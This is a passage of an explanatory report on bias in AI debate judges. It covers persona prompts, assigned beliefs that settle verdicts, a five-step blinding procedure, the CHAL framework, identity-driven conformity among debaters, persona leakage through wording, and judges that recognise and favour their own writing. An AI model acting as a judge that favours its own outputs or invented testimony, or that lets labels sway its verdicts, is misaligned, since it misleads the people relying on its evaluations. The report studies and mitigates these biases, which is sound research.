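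The lenient persona told the judge to give partial credit and not to penalise minor errors heavily. When the judges had to answer immediately, the persona lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by 10.2 points, from 86.79% to 76.59%, but Qwen3-14B's by only 0.11 points. Laddha and colleagues suggest that the weaker judge began to assess whether the attempt was reasonable, although its task was to check the final answer. Size alone does not explain the difference, because Qwen3-4B, which is half the size of the Llama model, became 2.15 points more accurate under the same persona.

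Longer reasoning did not reliably keep personas from affecting the judges' accuracy. The researchers compared immediate answers with answers given after up to 8,192 tokens of reasoning (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write). The table gives the difference in accuracy between each judge's best and worst persona.

| Judge | Immediate answer | Longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 1.06 points | 11.74 points |
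| Phi-4 | 0.55 points | 1.36 points |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.08 points | 0.49 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.39 points | 0.30 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.49 points | 6.15 points |

Phi-4-mini had the largest drop in accuracy in the study. With longer reasoning, it scored 87.61% without a persona and 75.70% with the strict persona. Laddha and colleagues attribute the drop to the persona having more opportunities to steer the judge during a longer chain of reasoning. This explanation fits the results for the first three models in the table but not the last two.

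These personas resemble scoring criteria more than characters with opinions, so the results are most relevant to the criteria route. The results show that a few sentences about how to grade can change a weak judge's verdicts, even when the judge is given the correct answer. But the judges read one answer at a time, so they had no contestant to favour. In the car-ban debate, a lenient judge might give both arguments higher scores, while a judge told to reward "freedom of choice" would favour the economist.

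The judges modelled on people with mainstream or sceptical beliefs about COVID-19 came closer to having opinions. Rahman and colleagues copied each persona from a real participant in their study. The prompt included details such as the participant's age, income, politics and religion, along with their answers to 13 questions, including whether masks protect against the virus. GPT-4o played the judge and both debaters, and the debaters could cite sources.

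Persona judges were 78.5% accurate when the debaters knew the judge's persona and could adapt their arguments to it, and 77.3% accurate when the debaters did not know it. Both figures are well above the accuracy of default judges, so the improvement did not depend much on debaters tailoring their arguments. Human judges were 70.1% accurate.

It may not have depended on the personas either. In debates, the persona judges agreed with the human judges' verdicts 66.1% of the time, compared with 67.9% for the default judges. If the personas had made GPT-4o reason like the people it imitated, agreement should have risen. The persona prompts also added rules about evidence, such as counting a quotation as verified only if it comes with a source address. Such rules could make a judge more accurate whatever its persona.

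### A judge that starts with one debater's belief

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reports an experiment that comes close to copying a debater's prompt. The researchers chose ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, and wrote one true and one false general belief about each. They then added ten narrower questions per topic, each with a true and a false answer.

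One topic was supersonic aircraft, and the false general belief was that they had never existed. A narrower question was whether US policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market or only supported exploratory research. Anyone who holds the false belief will find the second answer more plausible, although it is wrong.

Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each question for three rounds. One had to defend the true answer and reason from the true general belief, and the other the false answer and the false belief. The judge's system prompt contained one of these two beliefs and an instruction to respond "authentically from this perspective". The judge answered before the debate and again after it. Each debate appeared in both orders to offset position bias.

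The next table shows how often the judges were right, rounded to whole percentages. The first two columns of figures are for answers given after the debate.

| Judge | No assigned belief | True belief | False belief, before debate | False belief, after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 93% | 13% | 8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 90% | 99% | 17% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 95% | 18% | 27% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96% | 100% | 6% | 8% |
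| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91% | 100% | 4% | 20% |

Claude Sonnet 4 judged the same debates with either a true or a false belief in its prompt. It was right 93.4% of the time with the true belief and 8.1% with the false one, so the belief must have changed the winner in at least 85% of the debates. Swapping the "human" and "AI" labels in Haverals and Martin's experiment changed about a third of verdicts.

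Reading the debate did little to correct a false belief assigned to the judge. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved but were still wrong in most cases. GPT-5.2 became significantly less accurate, even though one debater had argued for the true answer throughout. When GPT-5.2 had no assigned belief, reading the debates raised its accuracy by 5.6 points.

A developer would not have noticed the problem from the judge's confidence, because Claude Sonnet 4 reported nearly the same average confidence after the debates with the true belief (82 out of 100) as with the false one (80).

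Carro and colleagues also tested whether adding a character description strengthens an assigned belief. They gave three small open models descriptions such as a sceptic with little scientific training and a lifelong fear of flying. Before the debate, the models' answers matched the assigned belief 76.3% of the time with the belief alone and 77.9% with the description added, a difference that was not statistically significant. This suggests that when a debater's prompt is copied into the judge's, the sentence stating a position matters more than the biography, at least in small models. A developer who removes "You are a libertarian economist" but leaves "Road use should have a price, and bans are coercive" may have removed the less important line.

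The instructions partly explain the size of these effects. The prompt for the final verdict required the judge to take its prior belief into account and not to rely on general knowledge, though the judge could change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the judges may have been following these instructions more than holding a belief. A viewpoint included in a prompt by accident would probably have a weaker effect because it comes without such instructions.

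People with real prior beliefs were easier to persuade than models. In the main debate experiment, human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. In panels of one person and two models, the gap in accuracy between judges with true beliefs and judges with false beliefs was 27 to 32 percentage points for people and 62 to 66 for models.

### Why one persona helps and another decides the debate

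Rahman and colleagues found that putting beliefs into the judge's prompt improved its judgement, but Carro and colleagues found that it led to verdicts that mostly repeated the belief. The most likely reason for the difference is how closely the belief matched the question under debate.

In the October 2026 experiment, the judge's belief was the premise that one debater had to argue from, and it practically settled the question. The beliefs about COVID-19 were broader and often didn't settle the question being debated. A judge who believes that masks work still has to find out whether homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. The reported accuracy also rules out a split between the two groups of judges as extreme as the one in the October experiment. If half of the personas were sceptical and the mainstream half had made no mistakes, the sceptical half would still have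 been right 57% of the time.

The instructions also differed. One study's persona prompts had stricter rules on evidence, and the other study told its judges to use their beliefs. Nobody has compared a debater's persona with an unrelated one on the same judge and the same debates, so the effect of the match between belief and question is still inferred from two quite different experiments.

In the car-ban debate, a judge that inherits the economist's prompt would plausibly accept, before reading any arguments, that coercion is wrong when a charge would work. The economist would then have to defend only the details of the charge, while the campaigner would have to persuade the judge to drop that assumption. A developer might get more careful verdicts by making the judge a retired magistrate who insists on evidence, or by combining several such characters in a jury.

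A judge can be biased even if its persona was chosen independently of the debaters. For example, a judge cast as the owner of a small plumbing firm may sympathise with the plumber in Argument A. A judge without a persona is also biased on some topics, because it has beliefs from its training. The main risk is giving the judge a persona that takes a position on the disputed point. A debater's persona almost always does, because the developer wrote it for that purpose.

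An inherited viewpoint is also harder to notice in use than in an experiment. Carro and colleagues gave their judges each belief equally often, so Claude Sonnet 4's average accuracy fell to about 51%, an obvious sign of trouble. In use, a judge that runs on the economist's prompt favours the economist in every debate. Its developer would see the economist keep winning, but that could equally mean the economist had the better arguments.

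## Hiding the debaters' identities from the judge

The developer writes the judge's prompt, so they can keep most persona information out of it. The obvious step is to delete the headings above the arguments, but persona information can also come from the conversation the judge runs in, a debater's name, a remark inside an argument or a fixed speaking order. A full blinding procedure deals with each of these separately.

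### Five steps, applied to the car-ban debate

Suppose the software that runs the invented car-ban debate stores the arguments like this:

> Entry by Economist-1, role "libertarian economist": As an economist, I see a ban as coercion where a charge would be enough. If drivers pay for the road space they use, the least useful trips will stop first.
>
> Entry by Campaigner-1, role "environmental campaigner": My libertarian opponent forgets the children near the market, who breathe exhaust every school day. A charge lets anyone with money go on poisoning them.

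After blinding, the judge's entire input could be:

> Question: Should the city ban private cars from its centre?
>
> Criteria: How well does each side support its claims and answer the other's objections?
>
> Argument K4: The other side forgets the children near the market, who breathe exhaust every school day. A charge lets anyone with money keep poisoning them.
>
> Argument T9: A ban is coercion when a charge would be enough. If drivers pay for the road space they use, the least useful trips will stop first.

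The developer first runs the judge in a new conversation that carries nothing over from the debate. This removes the debaters' system prompts and any argument the judge's own model wrote in an earlier turn. The same model can then play both a debater and the judge, as long as the software doesn't save memories between conversations.

Next, the developer passes the judge only the question, the arguments and the criteria. Copying them into an empty template is safer than deleting what looks revealing from the full log, because logs often contain details that are easy to overlook, such as a file name, the name of the underlying model or a debater's notes from before it argued. The criteria also need checking, because a one-sided rule would reintroduce a debater's viewpoint.

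The developer then replaces the debaters' names with random codes, in the headings and wherever the debaters address each other. Each debate needs new codes. If the economist were always "Argument A", a judge that preferred the letter A would favour the economist every time, and the developer could mistake this for a bias towards the persona. Within a debate, each debater keeps the same code so that the judge can follow who is answering whom. The developer stores the key separately and uses it only after the verdict.

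The fourth step removes the debaters' descriptions of themselves and each other. Phrases like "As an economist" and "my libertarian opponent" are also persona labels, and deleting them leaves the reasons intact. The edit is harder when the role is part of the reason, as in "In twenty years of advising cities, I have never seen a ban work." The model has never advised a city, so this sentence is invented testimony and should be removed.

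It is better to prevent sentences that reveal a debater's persona than to edit them out. The developer can tell the debaters to argue from their viewpoint without naming it or inventing personal experience. A second model that rewrites the arguments afterward might improve one side's case or weaken the other's. Any edits still needed should be deletions where possible and follow the same rules for both sides.

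Finally, the developer shuffles the order of the arguments. The judge may still prefer whichever argument comes first, but this no longer favours the same persona in every debate. If each debater makes only one argument, the judge can read the two in both orders. In a debate with several rounds, each reply has to follow the argument it answers, so the developer should choose at random who opens.

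The judge should have no persona either. A panel of persona-free judges can make the verdict less dependent on one model's quirks, but it doesn't replace blinding, because the judges may all share a bias, as the thirteen models did in Haverals and Martin's experiment.

Even after all five steps, a judge may guess the persona from words such as "coercion".

### CHAL, a framework that separates personas from judging

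Giovannelli and Kent built a similar separation into a debate framework called the Council of Hierarchical Agentic Language (CHAL). Each debater receives one of twelve personas, such as empiricist, rationalist or sceptic, and is told to use it as a lens for analysis, not as a set of conclusions to defend. The judge is a separate agent without a persona. It writes no arguments, holds no position on the topic and, by design, has no access to the debaters' personas. The user gives it a system of logic and a system of ethics to judge by.

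Before the first round, each debater writes down its position in a fixed format, listing its definitions, assumptions, evidence and claims and giving each a strength between 0 and 1. In every round, the debaters challenge specific items in each other's positions. The defender can refute a challenge, concede it or defer the question.

The judge rules on each challenge and its reply as a pair. It restates the disagreement, sets out both arguments as premises and conclusions, reasons about them and gives a verdict. The maximum number of pairs in a debate is:

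pairs = rounds × challenges per opponent × debaters × (debaters − 1)

With five rounds and five challenges per opponent, two debaters produce 50 pairs and three produce 150, close to the numbers in Giovannelli and Kent's experiments.

### The decision rule

For each pair, the judge gives both sides a logic score and an ethics score from 0 to 1. A weighted average combines the two:

combined score = logic weight × logic score + ethics weight × ethics score

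The weights add up to 1. The challenge succeeds if the challenger's combined score is higher than the defender's by at least a set threshold, and the reply succeeds if the defender's is higher by at least the same amount. Any smaller difference leaves the exchange unresolved.

One of the printed exchanges concerns free will. The supernaturalist argued that the experience of deliberating indicates that free will exists, and the empiricist objected that a feeling of having alternatives doesn't prove that there are any. Logic and ethics each had a weight of 0.5, and the threshold was 0.15.

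| | Logic | Ethics | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empiricist (challenger) | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| Supernaturalist (defender) | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.55 |

The challenge succeeded because the difference was exactly 0.15. In another exchange under the same settings, the defender scored higher on logic (0.8 against 0.6) but lower on ethics (0.3 against 0.5). Each side's combined score was therefore 0.55, and the exchange stayed unresolved. The result depends heavily on the choice of standards. When Giovannelli and Kent had the judge consider only ethics, the debater that usually lost under logic usually won.

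The threshold makes it harder for a small bias to reverse a verdict. Persona information would have to change the difference between the scores by at least 0.30, from +0.15 to −0.15, to turn a successful challenge into a successful reply. But a much smaller bias can turn an unresolved exchange into a defeat. Suppose the judge in the exchange about deliberation would have given the defender's logic 0.4 if it had not known which persona was speaking. The defender's combined score would then have been 0.60 and the difference 0.10, too small for the challenge to succeed.

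A biased verdict would also affect the rest of the debate. When a challenge succeeds, the defender has to weaken the part of its position that came under attack. A successful reply instead raises the strength of the defended item by 0.02, up to a total gain of 0.15. No claim can be stronger than its weakest support, and the overall strength of a position depends on its claims:

overall strength = average claim strength × number of claims / (number of claims + 1)

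One empiricist debater in the experiments began with three claims, with strengths of 0.70, 0.70 and 0.60. Their average, 0.67, multiplied by 3/4 gives an overall strength of 0.50. If a verdict biased by the debater's assigned viewpoint made it lower an assumption behind both of the stronger claims to 0.40, those claims would also drop to 0.40. The debater would then enter the next round with an overall strength of 0.35.

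### Persona names in the judge's explanations

CHAL's judge may not have been fully blind. Its printed explanations refer to the debaters as "Agent-Supernaturalist", "Agent-Phenomenologist" and "Agent-Empiricist". The sample configuration in GdKent's *CHAL*, the framework's public code repository, gives debaters names of this form. The most likely explanation is that the software withheld the persona descriptions but passed on the names, which reveal the personas just as well.

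The names may have made little difference where the content already revealed the persona, as when a debater defended the existence of a non-physical soul. They could matter more in exchanges about method. In one, the phenomenologist cited experiments in which people reported a sense of control over their actions, and the empiricist objected that people might construct such reports afterwards. The phenomenologist replied that many laboratories had replicated the result, but the judge ruled that replication doesn't show the reports to be accurate. It credited the objection to "Agent-Empiricist" and scored the two sides 0.575 and 0.425, again a difference of exactly 0.15. If the name had made the judge even slightly more inclined to trust the objection, the exchange would have been unresolved without the name.

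The problem looks easy to fix because the sample configuration has separate fields for a debater's name and persona. A user can enter a random code as the name and leave the persona unchanged.

CHAL shows how to keep the personas from the judge but not how much bias this removes, because neither the main text nor the appendices compare this judge with one that is told the personas. Giovannelli and Kent cite an exchange as confirmation that the judge applied the same standards to both sides. The empiricist had defined a statement about the physical world as meaningful only if it can be tested, and the supernaturalist replied that this rule can't be tested either. The judge sided with the supernaturalist, 0.9 to 0.3. The supernaturalist could easily have won by 0.6 despite a moderate bias against that side, so close exchanges would be a better place to look for bias.

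A proper comparison would not cost much. One five-round debate between two debaters cost about $2 with o4-mini, and the sample configuration saves a transcript. A researcher could have the judge score the saved transcripts again with the debaters identified only by random codes, without running new debates.

### Anonymous answers between debaters

Choi and colleagues compared labelled and unlabelled answers, but among debaters and without a separate judge. In their main experiments, five copies of a model answered the same question. Each copy then read its own answer and one peer's, and gave an updated answer. A majority vote decided the result.

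Choi and colleagues hid which answer was whose by changing the prompt, without retraining the model, a method they call response anonymization. Their standard prompt introduced the model's own answer with "This was your most recent opinion" and presented the peer's answer as coming from another agent. The anonymous version listed the two answers in random order as "Agent Opinion 1" and "Agent Opinion 2".

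One medical question was about a baby who still had diarrhoea after an intestinal infection. A copy of Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered that the baby temporarily lacked the enzyme for digesting milk sugar. Its peer chose fructose intolerance, even though most of the peer's reasoning was about milk. When the answers were labelled, the first copy reached the correct answer again, then mentioned the other agent's opinion and switched to fructose intolerance. When it read the same answers without labels, it compared the explanations and kept the correct answer.

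To measure this behaviour, the researchers looked only at cases in which the two answers differed. Conformity is the share of these cases in which the model adopts its peer's answer. Obstinacy is the share in which it keeps its own. The two can add up to less than 1, because the model sometimes switches to a third answer. The largest change came from Qwen2.5-32B on questions in professional medicine:

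| Prompt | Conformity | Obstinacy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Self" and "peer" labels | 0.800 | 0.192 | 0.608 |
| Anonymous | 0.512 | 0.488 | 0.024 |

With labels, the model followed its peer in four out of five disagreements. Without them, it chose the two answers almost equally often.

### Separating belief from identity

A model may follow its peer simply because the peer's answer is more convincing. Choi and colleagues therefore split the gap into a part that comes from belief and a part that comes from identity. In their mathematical model, a debater has a certain amount of belief in each possible answer and picks an answer with a probability equal to its share of the total. Reading an answer adds to the belief in it, and the amount added, called the identity weight, can differ between the debater's own answers and a peer's. This gives:

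conformity = (belief in peer's answer + peer weight) / total belief

obstinacy = (belief in own answer + own weight) / total belief

gap = (belief in peer's answer − belief in own answer + peer weight − own weight) / total belief

An invented example shows why the gap alone is not enough. Suppose a debater starts with a belief of 5 in its own answer and 3 in its peer's. After reading both, it adds a weight of 1 to its own answer and 3 to the peer's, which brings each to 6. Conformity and obstinacy are then both 6/12, and the gap is zero. The debater looks impartial, although it should have preferred its own answer. With equal weights of 2, conformity would be 5/12 and obstinacy 7/12, a gap of −0.17.

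The Identity Bias Coefficient is meant to isolate the effect of identity:

Identity Bias Coefficient = gap with labels − gap without labels

In the example, the coefficient is 0 − (−0.17) = 0.17. A positive coefficient means that labels push the debater towards its peer, and a negative one means that they push it towards its own answer. Mistral-7B showed a similar pattern on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. Its gap was 0.005 with labels and −0.082 without them, so the coefficient was 0.087.

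The researchers calculated the coefficient for five models on four sets of questions. It was positive in 18 of the 20 cases, so labels usually made models defer to their peers. Mistral-7B produced both negative values, −0.145 on school mathematics and −0.015 on medicine.

### Where anonymous answers still left a gap

Removing labels brought the gap closer to zero in 16 of the 20 cases. In the other four, it moved further away:

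| Model and questions | Gap with labels | Gap without labels |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, medicine | 0.151 | −0.157 |
| Mistral-7B, GPQA | 0.005 | −0.082 |
| Mistral-7B, everyday situations | 0.036 | −0.064 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, school mathematics | 0.036 | −0.054 |

Llama's result on medicine is the hardest to explain. All five debaters were copies of one model, and the anonymous prompt listed their answers in random order. Nothing in that prompt marked an answer as the debater's own, so the gap should have averaged zero. The gap of −0.157 could be chance, since the published figures have no margins of error, or the set-up may have contained some other clue.

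The result also affects the coefficient, which measures the difference in identity weights only if anonymization makes the weights equal and changes nothing else. Llama's coefficient on medicine is 0.307, but it would have been about 0.15 if the gap without labels had been zero, as the theory predicts. About half of the apparent identity bias therefore depends on this unexplained gap.

The label effect for judges is a similar difference, between the labelled and blind scores, and has a similar limitation. If the judge also identifies the persona from the wording, the resulting bias is in both scores and cancels out. A label effect of zero can therefore mean either that the judge is unaffected by personas or that it identified the persona without the label.

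Recognition through wording was hardly possible in Choi and colleagues' main experiments, because copies of the same model write in the same way. Debaters with different personas do not. The researchers repeated the medical test with five roles (assistant, doctor, psychologist, mathematician and programmer), and the gap that remained without labels was larger in all three models:

| Model | Same persona, no labels | Different personas, no labels |
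|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.027 | 0.083 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.024 | 0.055 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.036 | 0.071 |

The increases are small. They may have occurred because the debaters recognised answers written in their own role, or because the roles gave them different beliefs about medicine. Anonymization still removed most of the gap, which had been 0.457 for Qwen2.5-7B with labels.

### Fewer bad switches, but similar accuracy

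Choi and colleagues measured two possible effects of deferring to a peer: how often debaters abandoned a correct answer for a peer's wrong one, and how often they replaced a wrong answer after seeing a correct one. For Qwen2.5-32B on medicine, removing labels reduced the first rate by 64.3% and the second by only 14.9%.

Overall accuracy still stayed about the same in the three models they checked, partly because these rates cover only disagreements between a correct and an incorrect answer, while accuracy covers all questions. The researchers also prove that, in their mathematical model, one round of debate does not change the expected probability of a correct answer, with or without labels, if all debaters start from the same beliefs.

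A simple case shows why. Suppose a debater's belief is 6 in the correct answer and 4 in a wrong one, so it is right with a probability of 0.6. It now reads an answer that adds 2. The answer comes from a debater with the same beliefs, so there is a 0.6 chance that it is correct, which would raise the probability to 8/12, and a 0.4 chance that it is wrong, which would lower it to 6/12. The average is still 0.6:

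0.6 × 8/12 + 0.4 × 6/12 = 0.6

Hiding identities stops debaters from giving an answer extra weight because of its source, but provides no new evidence about the question. Blinding a judge may likewise leave its accuracy unchanged even if many individual verdicts change.

The figures themselves do not carry over to a separate judge. A debater has already committed to an answer and may defer to a peer or defend its own work, while a judge in a fresh context has no answer of its own in the debate. The labels were also only "yours" or "another agent's", not personas such as "libertarian economist". Even among debaters, the coefficient depended on the set-up. It rose from the first round to the second, and for Qwen2.5-7B it fell when each debater read four peers instead of one. All five models are also small or medium-sized and much less capable than those of late 2026.

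### Is the speaker's identity useful evidence?

A blinded judge can still assess an argument, because an argument gives reasons that the judge can check. For example, the judge can look for gaps in "if drivers pay for road space, the least useful trips will stop first." A real speaker's expertise can be a reason to believe a claim, so blinding could discard useful information. This objection is strongest for testimony, such as "Charges work, believe me," where the listener has to rely on the speaker's word.

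How much testimony is worth depends on how much likelier the speaker is to say something if it is true than if it is false. Suppose a real transport economist is right about 80% of questions like whether a charge will reduce traffic. She would say "yes" with a probability of 0.8 if the charge will work and 0.2 if it won't. A listener who began at 50% should now be 80% confident that it will work:

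0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

A model that has to defend the charge will say "yes" in both cases, so its statement leaves the listener at 50%:

0.5 × 1 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.5

A model called an economist can still persuade the judge with its arguments, because a developer who dictates its conclusion cannot guarantee that there are good reasons for it.

Concessions are an exception. If the debater defending the charge admits that the street by the market needs a ban, it is speaking against its instructions, so the admission is more informative than its other statements. But a blinded judge can recognise this too, because the earlier rounds show which side the debater was on.

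Many arguments also contain factual claims that a judge can't check by reasoning alone. In one CHAL debate, the empiricist cited "Doe et al. (2024)" for the claim that brain recordings predict decisions with more than 90% accuracy. "Doe" is a common placeholder name, and the judge's explanation gives no sign that it checked whether the study exists. It accepted the description of the study's methods and gave the defender 0.8 for logic. The judge needed access to the study, and knowing that the debater was an "empiricist" would not have helped. Blinding should therefore leave citations in place so that someone can check the evidence.

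### A test with a doctor persona

Choi and colleagues agree that identity can be useful when it reflects a real difference in expertise. They tested whether anonymization makes debaters ignore an expert, using Qwen2.5-7B on medical questions. With "self" and "peer" labels, debaters adopted the answer of a peer with a doctor persona in 52.17% of disagreements, and of a peer with a general assistant persona in 64.29%. Without labels, both rates fell by a third, to 34.78% and 42.86%.

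Working alone, the doctor persona and the assistant each answered about 80% of the questions correctly, so the doctor role gave the model no measurable expertise on this test.

The experiment provides little evidence about whether debaters would defer to a doctor they could identify. The printed prompts label answers as the debater's own or another agent's but don't name the other agent's role, so a debater could have known that its peer was a "doctor" only from the text of the answer. The sample may also have been very small. The percentages match fractions such as 12 of 23 and 9 of 14 with labels, and 8 of 23 and 6 of 14 without, so the identical drops could come from a few dozen cases.

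Debaters sometimes differ in ways that affect their reliability. One may have access to the city's traffic data while the other relies on what it learned in training. If debater T9 has the data, the judge should be told that T9 could look up traffic counts, since this is relevant to its figures, but not that T9 is an economist. If one debater runs on a stronger model, its arguments should already be better, and naming the model could lead the judge to count that advantage twice.

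### When the judge has to know the role

A judge can't be blind to the persona if its task is to assess how well a model plays it. For example, someone building a debate trainer for students may want a convincing libertarian economist. A reply can do well when judged on its argument and badly when judged on its portrayal of the persona. If the economist concedes that only a ban will protect children, this may be the strongest argument in the debate but a poor portrayal of a libertarian.

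A developer who needs to assess both how well a debater plays its role and who wins the debate should do so in separate conversations. One judge gets the role description and scores the portrayal, and another gets only the blinded arguments and picks the winner. If a single judge did both in one reply, it would have the role description in its context while assessing the arguments.

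## Clues to the persona that remain in the wording

Persona leakage can survive every step of the blinding procedure, because a persona influences which words, examples and premises a debater chooses.

### Two car-ban arguments without their labels

In the car-ban debate, a blinded judge might read:

> Argument T9: A ban is coercion when a charge would be enough. If drivers pay for the road space they use, the least useful trips will stop first, and a plumber with a van full of tools can still get to work.
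>
> Argument K4: Children near the market breathe exhaust every school day. Only a ban gives them clean air, because a charge lets anyone with money go on poisoning them.

Neither text names a role, but both contain clues to one:

| Clue | Argument T9 | Argument K4 |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | "coercion", "pay for the road space" | "exhaust", "poisoning" |
| Example | A tradesman who needs his van | Schoolchildren near a market |
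| Tone | Detached, compares costs | Accusing |
| Unstated premise | People may drive if they cover the cost | Nobody should be able to buy the right to pollute |

An editor could replace the vocabulary and soften the tone. The premises are much harder to remove because each argument depends on its own.

Clues can also lead a judge to the wrong persona. A trade union official might have mentioned the plumber too, and a judge could take K4 for a worried parent. A wrong guess can bias the verdict too, so persona leakage is a problem even when the judge can't identify the actual persona.

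### Recovering a persona from what an agent writes

Alavi and Nozari (2026), in *When Agents Shop for You*, tested whether a persona remains recognisable after the obvious clues are deleted. They gave a model a description of a consumer and had it discuss headphones with a model playing the seller, running 60 conversations for each of six descriptions. The descriptions ranged from a graduate student on a tight budget to a serious audiophile. None stated a maximum price, but the researchers had matched each to one between $50 and $500. Another model then read each conversation and estimated the most the buyer would pay.

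The estimates followed the hidden prices closely, rising by an average of one dollar for each extra dollar in the hidden price (a slope of 1.00). When the buyer instead received a dollar budget and an order to keep it secret, the slope was only 0.21, so the character description revealed more than the secret budget did.

When Alavi and Nozari then removed the buyer's occupation, lifestyle, possessions and financial vocabulary from the conversations, the slope fell only to 0.93. The remaining clues were in the buyer's behaviour, such as the student's repeated questions about whether a better model was worth another $40. Likewise, an economist persona that compares costs in every paragraph could remain recognisable even if the debater is told not to name its persona and an editor deletes every economic term.

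Claude Haiku 4.5 played every part in this experiment, so the reader may have been unusually good at interpreting how the same model plays a student. The researchers also deleted the clues only after the conversation had ended, so the seller had already responded to them and its recommendations could still reflect the buyer's persona. Similarly, in a debate, a reply in which the campaigner attacks "putting a price on everything" can reveal the opponent's persona to the judge.

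Even simple word statistics can reveal a persona. In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, Roytburg and Ippolito (2026) analysed 145,090 posts and comments from a simulated social network. Its agents had 43 personas copied from accounts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. A classifier that used only words and short letter sequences identified the right persona for 32.6% of texts, compared with 2.3% by chance.

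The same method correctly attributed 92% of texts to one of five underlying models, and 90% when the personas were absent from its training data. In a debate between different models, the judge may therefore recognise the model more easily than the persona. Running all debaters on one model removes that clue.

The persona result probably overstates how well a judge could identify a persona from a short debate. The classifier was trained on labelled texts by the same personas, and the agents' prompts contained up to five of each account's earlier posts. A one-line persona such as "You are a libertarian economist" gives a debater much less to imitate.

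### What PersonaEval and MatrAIx measure

*PersonaEval* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) directly tests whether language models can tell who is speaking. A model reads two turns of dialogue, with the first speaker named, and assigns probabilities to four possible second speakers (five for items taken from videos), each with a short profile. The 28,565 items come from English novels, Chinese screenplays and videos in which experts explain a subject at five levels of difficulty.

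| Model | Correct role ranked first | Correct role in top two |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.8% | 92.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 64.8% | 90.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62.0% | 91.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.2% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 40.9% | 83.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 33.4% | 71.6% |

Twenty human volunteers averaged 90.8% on only 50 items, all of which DeepSeek-R1 had answered wrongly with high confidence. Their score shows that people can solve items a strong model gets wrong, but it does not measure the gap between people and models on the full test.

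The models' modest scores probably understate how often a blinded judge would recognise a persona, because Zhou and colleagues deliberately made the test hard. They started with more than 110,000 items and discarded those in which another model, Qwen-max, gave the correct role a probability above 50%. For the novels and screenplays, they also chose wrong candidates whose profiles resembled the right one. Debate personas such as a libertarian economist and an environmental campaigner should be much easier to tell apart.

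One of the errors shows how a judge might infer the wrong persona. In a scene from *Harry Potter*, Harry wonders why Ron doesn't understand him, and the next speaker replies to Harry. A later version of Gemini 2.5 Pro attributed the reply to Hermione because its measured tone seemed unlike Ron, overlooking the plainer clue in Harry's thoughts.

All of these models are old by late-2026 standards. Models trained to reason at length generally did better. For example, QwQ-32B scored 54.0%, while Qwen2.5-32B, which is the same size, scored 37.7%. Current judges may therefore be better at recognising roles, which would make blinding harder.

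*MatrAIx* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents followed their assigned style in 91.5% of trials. This figure measures how consistently agents expressed a style, not how well a judge could recognise a persona. The researchers tested ten attributes, including politeness, use of jargon and commenting style in code, across surveys, chats, websites and apps. For each attribute and setting, five personas had the attribute and five had its opposite. Claude Opus 4.8 played the personas and then judged whether the target style appeared in their behaviour.

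The judge knew which attribute to look for, so it never had to guess a persona. It found the declared style in 185 of 200 trials and the opposite style in 181 of the 200 where the persona called for it, or 91.5% overall. No human checked the individual verdicts. When GPT-5.6-sol played the personas, the overall rate fell to 79.2%.

The MatrAIx result still matters for blinding because it shows that a persona's style usually reaches the output, where a judge could notice it. But when GPT-5.6-sol played 20 personas with a rambling style, none of them rambled, so leakage depends on how well the debater's model can play the role.

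### Recognising and favouring one's own writing

These experiments show that a reader can find traces of a persona, but they do not show that the traces change a verdict. The closest tests of whether such traces affect verdicts involve judges that recognise their own writing.

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked models to pick out their own news summaries. GPT-4 was right 73.5% of the time when it compared its summary with one by a person or another model. The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to become better or worse at this task. The better a model recognised its own summaries, the more it preferred them.

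Recognition was harder when the models saw only one summary at a time. A debate judge normally reads both sides, so it can use the contrast between them to infer the personas.

Later work found that much of the apparent self-preference had another cause. A judge that gets a question wrong may also be bad at judging other models' answers to it. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) therefore compared a judge's choices between its own inferior answer and a better one with its choices when another model's inferior answer replaced its own.

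excess self-preference = preference for own inferior answer − preference for another model's inferior answer

Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained after this correction, and the earlier findings on summaries no longer held. On one set of news articles, GPT-4 gave its own inferior summaries an average probability of 49.2%, which was 17.8 points lower than it gave other models' inferior summaries. Recognising a text's author does not always make a judge favour that text.

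### Disguising the author by rewording

Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tried to reduce self-preference by making it harder for models to recognise their own answers. The models answered multiple-choice questions about long texts and gave a short reason for each answer. Each then judged its own answers against those of other models. The most important cases were those where the judge's own answer was wrong and the other was right.

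The researchers had another model replace two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. The table gives the results for four of the nine judges. The accuracy columns cover only cases where the judge's own answer was wrong, while the recognition columns cover all cases.

| Judge | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Self-recognition before | Self-recognition after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 26.8% | 33.5% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
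| Kimi-K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.3% | 31.4% | 76.2% | 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% | 46.2% | 42.8% |

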